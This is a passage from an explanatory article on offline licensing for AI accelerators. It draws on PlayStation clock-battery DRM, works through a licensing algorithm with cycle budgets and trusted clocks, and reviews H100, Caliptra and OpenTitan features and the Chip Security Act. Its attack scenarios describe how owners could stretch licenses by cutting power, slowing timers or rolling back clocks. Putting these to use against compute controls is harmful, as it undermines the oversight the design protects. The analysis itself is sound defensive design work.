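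Sony had apparently built this check to protect trophies. Destructoid quoted Lance McDonald, who modifies console software, as saying that the PlayStation 4 has an internal clock that users can't see or change, so that nobody can claim to have earned a trophy earlier than they did. The whole console therefore depended on a cheap battery because of a minor feature. In April 2021, Techdirt's *PlayStation Y2K-Like Battery Bug About To Become A Problem* noted that Sony had not promised a fix, and that the only alternatives were complicated workarounds on consoles with altered firmware.

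Sony changed the firmware that September. D'Angelo (2021) reported in *PS4 Firmware Update Reportedly Fixes Issue When CMOS Battery Dies* that, in a test, a console with a dead battery ran games again after the 9.0 update. Sony's release notes did not mention the change, but The FPS Review quoted the gaming site Eurogamer as saying that its technical team, Digital Foundry, had confirmed it. Players could still earn trophies, but the console recorded them without a date, according to TechRadar's *Sony finally fixes the PS4 system clock battery issue*.

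Sony's newer PlayStation 5 had a similar problem. VGC's *PS5 reportedly no longer loses functionality when its CMOS battery dies* described a test in which an update had fixed it for every kind of game except those from a PlayStation Plus subscription. A subscription game's license is valid only while the customer subscribes, and an offline console cannot verify that (Ubergizmo, 2021).

Sony could drop the clock check for purchased games because their licenses had no expiry date, but subscription games still needed it. The console in the PlayStation 4 test fell back to a date in 1969, which would make every subscription look valid. Like a subscription, an AI chip's license expires, so the chip can't ignore a dead battery. It could run at reduced speed until it received a signed time, which would be less disruptive than stopping completely.

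### The 30-day timer of 2026

In spring 2026, customers noticed that newly purchased PlayStation games had a time limit. Notebookcheck's *Latest PlayStation update adds problematic DRM to some digital games* (2026) described a PlayStation 4 game, bought on 14 April, whose information page showed the start and end of a valid period. Customers who tested the system believed they would have to connect every 30 days.

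The timer again depended on the clock battery. CGMagazine's *PlayStation License Checks Confirmed, Requires Forced ‘Check Ins’ Online Every 30 Days* described a test in which two newly purchased games stopped loading after the battery was removed from a PlayStation 5 Pro. Tom's Hardware quoted a user who had the same result with a game bought the day before.

The reports of monthly checks were wrong. Sony said that customers have to connect only once after buying a game, according to VGC's *PlayStation finally explains 30-day timer for digital games*. Sony did not explain the purpose of the timer. The most popular theory was that people had been buying games, copying the permanent licenses with hacked consoles and then claiming refunds. Making the first license temporary would prevent this. If the theory is right, the attackers exploited the license and the refund rules without tampering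 with the clock.

According to Engadget's *Sony says your PlayStation won't check for game licenses every 30 days*, Microsoft planned daily online checks for its Xbox One console in 2013 but dropped the plan after customers objected. Chip manufacturers could face similar pressure from their customers, who buy in far larger quantities, and might find it hard to keep strict licensing unless the law required their competitors to do the same.

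### Why an AI chip is a harder case

DRM clocks protect things of little value. Renting a film costs a few dollars, so a customer who keeps it past its expiry date saves at most that much. An advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and if an hour of its use is worth $2, a license that lasts 30 days too long is worth $1,440 to the owner, or $144 million across a cluster of 100,000 chips. An attacker with that much to gain can afford equipment and specialists that no film renter would pay for. A clock that was good enough for rentals may therefore be far too weak for AI chips.

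Most players and phones also go online eventually, and the service can then correct their clocks or refuse the next license. A DRM clock therefore usually has to stay accurate only for the few weeks between connections. An isolated chip may never connect, and an owner who has stopped cooperating will keep it offline.

In one respect, AI chips are easier to protect than films. A film's protection fails as soon as one person releases an unprotected copy, because everyone else can watch that copy without a license. Computing power can't be copied this way, so an owner who opens a chip and replaces its clock unlocks only that chip. If the work cost $5,000 a chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $500 million, not counting the chips the owner damaged while learning how to do it.

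This advantage disappears if the chips share a weakness that software can exploit. Game consoles face this risk even though each one, like an AI chip, is a separate piece of hardware. *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (Schneier on Security, 2021) quotes a report that a hacking group claimed to have found root keys that decrypt the PlayStation 5's firmware. Attackers who can read the firmware can search it for flaws, and a flaw found in one console may be exploitable on all of them. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who wrote the post, doubts that anyone can make a hack-proof computer, "especially when the system is physically in the hands of the hackers".

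For AI chips, an error in the firmware that checks the date could let one file unlock an entire cluster, even if each chip's clock resisted physical attack. A secret key shared by all chips would be just as dangerous. The code that reads the clock and enforces the license should therefore be small enough for outside experts to examine in full, and any secret in a chip should be unique to that chip.

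## A combined design, worked through, and what current accelerators can run

The code that enforces a license can fit on one printed page. The design below is an illustration that nobody has built or tested. It combines a cycle budget with a begin date and an end date, so the chip stops when it uses up the budget or reaches the end date, whichever comes first.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a similar license for AI agents. They point out that the budget has to be in a unit the hardware can count, such as operations or running time. Their description of the hardware does not specify how an offline chip would detect that the license had expired.

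In the illustration, each license contains the ID of one chip, a license number, the time of signing, a begin date, an end date and a cycle budget. For a chip that runs at up to 1.7 GHz, a 30-day license has a budget of 4.4 × 10^15 cycles, or 720 hours at 6.12 × 10^12 cycles per hour. The chip keeps track of *used*, the number of cycles charged to the current license, and *bound*, the lower bound on the time.

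### The algorithm

```
BOOT
  check the firmware's signature and minimum version
  read license, bound and used from protected memory
  if the record is missing or damaged: go to RENEWAL
  if the battery-backed clock has stopped: go to RENEWAL
  go to RUN

RUN (repeat for each hour)
  bound = later of bound and the battery-backed clock
  if the next license has reached its begin date:
      switch to it and set used to 0
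  if bound is before the begin date: halt
  if bound + 1 hour is after the end date: halt
  if used + 1 hour of cycles exceeds the budget: halt
  save used + 1 hour of cycles
  save bound (without a battery-backed clock: bound + 1 hour)
  compute until the timer shows 1 hour
      or the hour's cycles run out
  add the cycles and time actually counted to used and bound

POWER LOSS
  working memory clears
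  the next BOOT starts from the saved values

TIME STAMP (signed, without a nonce)
  bound = later of bound and the stamp

RENEWAL
  make a nonce and note the timer reading a
  send the nonce with a signed report of used and bound
  when an answer arrives, note the timer reading b
  check its signature, chip ID, nonce and license number
  bound = signing time + (b - a)
  set the battery-backed clock to bound
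  save the new license and bound, then go to RUN
```

The chip counts each hour of cycles before running it, so an owner can't avoid the count by cutting the power just before a save. A chip without a battery-backed clock also adds the hour to *bound* in advance. If the power then fails partway through, *bound* can be up to an hour ahead of the true time, and repeated failures add to the error. The error makes the license end early, which doesn't benefit the owner, and the next renewal corrects it. A chip with a battery-backed clock doesn't need to add time in advance, because its clock keeps running after the power fails.

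At renewal, the chip sets *bound* to the latest time that the signed answer allows, so the owner can't lengthen the license by holding the answer back. If the owner renews early, the new license doesn't start until its begin date, and its budget never adds to the current one.

A designer could build three versions of this algorithm. The clock-backed version runs it as printed. The counter-only version leaves out the lines about the battery-backed clock. The nonce-at-boot version also leaves out those lines, and it goes to RENEWAL at every power-on. If the current license hasn't expired, the issuer's answer keeps the same end date and the remaining budget. This version follows the same principle as Petrie's off-switch, in which every allowance starts at zero at power-on. But *bound* also rises while the chip is idle, so an owner can't keep a licensed chip on standby for months and use it later.

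### One 30-day license in six situations

Suppose the issuer signs a license on day 0 that is valid until day 30, and the owner loads it immediately. The chip runs at full speed whenever it has power. It also compares its internal clocks, which prevents the owner from slowing the timer by more than 5 percent.

In normal use, the chip saves 720 hourly records and reaches both limits on day 30. An owner who requests the next license on day 27 has it ready in time, and the chip switches to it without stopping.

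Suppose the chip has no power from day 10 to day 17. A counter-only chip resumes with *bound* at day 10 and 20 days of cycles left, so it stops on day 37, a week late. A clock-backed chip reads day 17 from its clock and stops on day 30, with a week of its cycle budget unused. A nonce-at-boot chip can't start when power returns on day 17 until the issuer answers. If the issuer agrees, the chip runs until day 30. If not, the license has in effect ended on day 10.

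An owner might instead cut the power after every 59 minutes of operation, hoping to avoid the hourly save. If each restart takes 10 minutes, a counter-only chip stops after 34.5 days instead of 30, but it computes for only 708 hours instead of 720, because it counts each interrupted hour in full. A clock-backed chip still stops on day 30, after about 616 hours of work. A nonce-at-boot chip would need a new answer from the issuer every 69 minutes, and an issuer that received hundreds of requests from one chip would probably investigate.

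Slowing the timer by 5 percent delays the end date to day 31.6 in all three versions. In the clock-backed version, the owner would also have to slow the battery-backed clock, because the chip uses whichever reading is later. But a chip running at full speed would still use up its cycle budget and halt on day 30. The owner could use the extra 1.6 days only by running the chip at 95 percent of full speed or less, which would spread the same work over a longer period. The cycle budget therefore removes most of the reason to slow the timer, provided the meter counts cycles of the clock that drives the arithmetic units.

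The owner can set the clock back only in the clock-backed version. If the owner sets it from day 29 to day 2, the chip keeps its saved bound of day 29 and stops on day 30. A more careful owner would switch the chip off on day 29, wait a month, and set the clock to just after the last saved time before switching the chip on again. The chip would then accept the false date and run its last day a month late. The clock must therefore accept new settings only in signed messages. An owner of a counter-only chip could try restoring an old memory record instead, but the record's sequence number would no longer match the chip's monotonic counter.

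Withholding a time stamp helps the owner only with the counter-only version. After the week without power, loading a stamp signed on day 17 would raise *bound* to day 17, and the chip would stop on day 30. If the owner doesn't load the stamp, the chip runs until day 37. A clock-backed chip already has the date. A nonce-at-boot chip can't run until it receives the issuer's answer, so withholding that answer only keeps the chip off.

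### The greatest overrun

An owner can combine several of these attacks. The table gives the worst case for each version, again assuming that the timer and any battery-backed clock run at most 5 percent slow.

| Version | Longest running time | Latest date the chip can run | What the limit on the date requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter only | 31.6 days | No limit | Nothing in this version can limit the date |
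| Counter with battery-backed clock | 31.6 days | 1.6 days after the end date | A clock and battery that the owner can't tamper with |
| Fresh nonce at every boot | 31.6 days | 1.6 days after the end date | Nonces that never repeat and that a power cut erases |

In all three versions, the chip does no more work than 30 days at full speed would allow.

With the counter alone, the algorithm limits the chip to 720 hours of use, because *Bound* starts at day 0, rises by an hour before each hour of use, and can't pass day 30. If the timer is 5 percent slow, each of those hours lasts about 63 minutes, so the chip can run for up to 31.6 days in total.

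None of this limits how much time passes between hours of use. If an owner switched on a counter-only chip for only one hour a day, its "30-day" license would last 720 days. After five years in storage, the chip could still run for any hours that remained.

This gap is largest when the issuer most needs the chips to stop. Suppose the issuer refuses all renewals on day 5, when each of 100,000 H100s has 25 days left. Owners of counter-only chips could save those 2.5 million chip-days for as long as they liked. In that time, the chips could do about 1.8 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, or 7 × 10^25 at 40 percent of peak, which is close to the size of training run that US developers once had to report. Chips using either of the other versions would stop by about day 32.

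The nonce-at-boot version matches the clock-backed version's limit without a battery because it never has to measure time spent powered off. A chip still running under a license has had power since it made the nonce, so its powered-on time equals the time that has passed since then. An owner could move the chip on a portable power supply without losing the license, but the license would still expire on schedule.

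### What each version costs an honest operator

All three versions need one license per chip every 30 days, or 100,000 a month for a cluster of 100,000 chips. They differ mainly when chips lose power.

Suppose each chip in the cluster loses power twice a month, for repairs, updates or ordinary failures. In the counter-only version, an unexpected cut wastes half an hour of license time on average, so the operator loses about 0.14 percent of the allowance. The operator can avoid this loss in planned shutdowns by waiting for the end of the hour. Time without power doesn't count against the license, however long a repair takes.

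The clock-backed version wastes the same half hour of cycles, and time without power also counts toward the end date. A chip that spends a week in repair loses a week of a 30-day license. Licenses on spare chips also expire in storage, so the operator of an isolated cluster would need to renew a spare's license before putting it into service. The operator also has to keep track of the batteries. None of this seems serious for a company that already schedules maintenance on thousands of servers.

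The computing time lost under the nonce-at-boot version depends on how quickly the issuer's reply reaches the chip. If each chip loses power twice a month, the cluster needs 200,000 extra exchanges a month. If the operator sends the requests by email and each chip waits 10 minutes, the cluster loses about 33,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.05 percent of its capacity. If the operator needs a courier who takes a day, the loss rises to 200,000 chip-days a month, or 6.7 percent. Longer licenses would not reduce the loss, because every power cut requires a new exchange no matter how much time was left on the license.

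The clock-backed version therefore looks best for isolated clusters. Apart from regular renewals, it needs a nonce exchange only when its clock stops, which should be rare if the batteries are healthy. For operators who can email the issuer within minutes, the nonce-at-boot version gives nearly the same protection with far less hardware. The counter-only version is the easiest to operate, and it is enough if the issuer only wants to cap the work done between renewals.

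### What accelerators on sale in 2025 and 2026 offer

AI chips, or accelerators, already contain some of the parts this design needs. Most of the public evidence concerns Nvidia's H100. In April 2026, Ansari still considered its confidential computing feature the most relevant one for AI governance. Confidential computing protects a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. The H100's protected area is on the accelerator itself, while many similar systems protect only the main processor.

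Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, describes secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. A security controller that Nvidia calls the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot from it. Petrie inferred from the rollback protection that secure permanent memory must hold the minimum firmware version, but he could not determine how much of that memory was free for other uses. The controller also appears to be separate from the GPU, in which case an owner could try to interfere with the wires between them.

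The H100 can also sign reports about itself. Drawing on the RAND work, Ansari describes keys that the manufacturer fuses into the GPU, signed firmware, and attestation reports that protected software on the main processor can verify. When the 2024 proposals were written, this protection covered only one GPU at a time, which seriously limits its use for verifying a large training run but not for a license that applies to one chip. Petrie was unsure whether the reports include the minimum firmware version. If they don't, an issuer can't tell whether a chip would still accept older firmware without licensing.

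GPUs commonly have counters that programs use to measure how long a calculation takes, and these can supply the readings *a* and *b* in the algorithm. They stop when the power goes off, and they are rarely protected against the owner, because a manufacturer that designed them for measuring performance had no reason to protect them.

The H100 features that these authors describe do not include a protected real-time clock or a battery. O'Gara and colleagues say both still need research, including on how to stop an owner from slowing the clock by manipulating its power supply or surroundings. This suggests that such a clock is not a standard feature, though some accelerators may have one. Petrie described public documentation on AI chip security as "quite limited", and he based his conclusion about the H100's secure memory on two sentences in a product brief.

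Manufacturers' public positions may also understate what they can do. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia staff telling him that the company could track its chips' locations. Nvidia belongs to an industry association that had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A trusted clock is a different feature, but the episode shows why a datasheet that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that the manufacturer couldn't build it.

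### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Open designs are easier to assess because anyone can read them. Petrie and colleagues suggested two, Caliptra and OpenTitan, as starting points for an enclosed processor that would supervise an AI chip. According to Ansari, they wanted the public to be able to check the code and circuits that verify the rules.

Caliptra is a security block that chip designers build into a larger processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched the project in 2022. The block checks firmware at startup, keeps the chip's identity keys and signs reports about what the chip is running. It could therefore handle much of the BOOT step and sign the request in the RENEWAL step. But it gets its clock signal and power from the processor around it, and it has no flash memory of its own to store a count that changes every hour. To use Caliptra for licensing, a designer would have to add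 protected storage and an independent clock.

OpenTitan comes closer to supporting the whole algorithm. Its main design is a security chip with a small processor, flash memory, one-time memory and a random number generator. Because the flash is inside the chip, an owner can't copy and restore it as easily as flash on a circuit board. OpenTitan also has a timer that keeps running while the rest of the chip sleeps, and a circuit that compares the faster clocks with a slow one and reports an error if they disagree. A licensing design could use that circuit to limit how far an owner could slow the timer.

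OpenTitan's "always-on" timer runs only while the chip has power. Neither project supplies a battery, since both are designs for circuits on a chip. A manufacturer could put an OpenTitan chip, a battery and a crystal inside one tamper-resistant enclosure and run the clock-backed version on them. It would also have to make the AI chip require OpenTitan's approval, with no way for the owner to bypass the check. For example, the AI chip could check a signed answer to a fresh nonce every hour. Otherwise the owner could just disconnect the clock.

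### Firmware, new boards and new silicon

Some of the algorithm could run on chips that owners already have, while other parts need hardware that those chips probably lack.

| Part of the design | Smallest change that would add it |
| --- | --- |
| Checking licenses and dates, and requesting a nonce at every boot | Firmware update |
| Counting cycles | Firmware update, if it can stop the host from resetting the existing counters |
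| Comparing independent clocks | Firmware update if the chip has a suitable second oscillator, otherwise new silicon |
| Saving the count every hour | New board with protected flash, or a chip with more secure memory |
| Battery-backed secure clock | New board with a battery and a tamper-resistant enclosure |
| Petrie's thousands of security blocks | New silicon |

The counter-only version is harder to add by firmware than it looks. With 60 of the spare fuse bits that Petrie hoped to use, a chip could record five years of monthly licenses but not hourly use, so the owner would lose the rest of the month's license after a power cut.

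The nonce-at-boot version doesn't need a saved count. It resembles the variant Petrie suggested for chips without secure memory, with a signing time and an end date added to the regulator's reply. It needs random numbers that the owner can't predict or repeat, but a chip with confidential computing must already generate such numbers for its encryption keys. A manufacturer could therefore offer this version first, even though it burdens operators of isolated clusters the most.

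Petrie estimated that a hardware version would take two to four years, citing the CNAS report. For firmware, he made his own rough guesses in 2024 of three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Those guesses cover a cycle budget without date checks. Date checks would add little code, but testing how the timer behaves across thousands of chips would probably take longer than writing the checks.

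He expected the work to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some gaming GPUs in 2021, because a license doesn't have to distinguish between workloads. Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and owners who kept that driver could go on mining at full speed. Petrie warns that attackers could likewise exploit a single flawed, signed firmware release indefinitely on any chip that hasn't yet raised its minimum firmware version past it. He recommends thorough testing before each release, outside reviewers and rewards for people who report flaws privately.

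Another difficulty is that somebody has to install the update on chips already in use. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases, with an attestation report as proof. These incentives might work for established companies, but they would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty to protect and can keep a chip offline with its old firmware. The manufacturer would have to install the licensing firmware and raise the minimum version before selling any chip that might be smuggled.

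Two years after Petrie's estimate, the technology was still at an early stage. In April 2026, Ansari rated built-in off-switches "requires R&D", the same as on-chip metering. Ansari rated licensing that builds on existing commercial security features "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. That rating does not cover a version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

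What a chip does when its license expires may be the easiest part of the design for a manufacturer to accept. RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping it. An operator could still run diagnostics and request a new license through the chip's normal software. This would also limit the damage from a false expiry, although 100,000 chips at 1 percent would still do as much work as 1,000 licensed ones.

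### Legal and product status in late 2026

The US Chip Security Act does not appear to require a trusted clock for licenses, and Nvidia's location-tracking software does not appear to include one. Eastland reported in early December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the annual defense legislation, which Congress still had to pass. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows periodic audits as one way to comply. It also limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes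 law, which would probably rule out a clock that no chip yet has. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not force companies to build in remote shutdown. Eastland also reported that Nvidia would require customers outside the US that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. O'Gara and colleagues describe locating a chip by the delay in its replies, but this method needs an accurate clock only at the server that sends the request, and an isolated chip could not reply.
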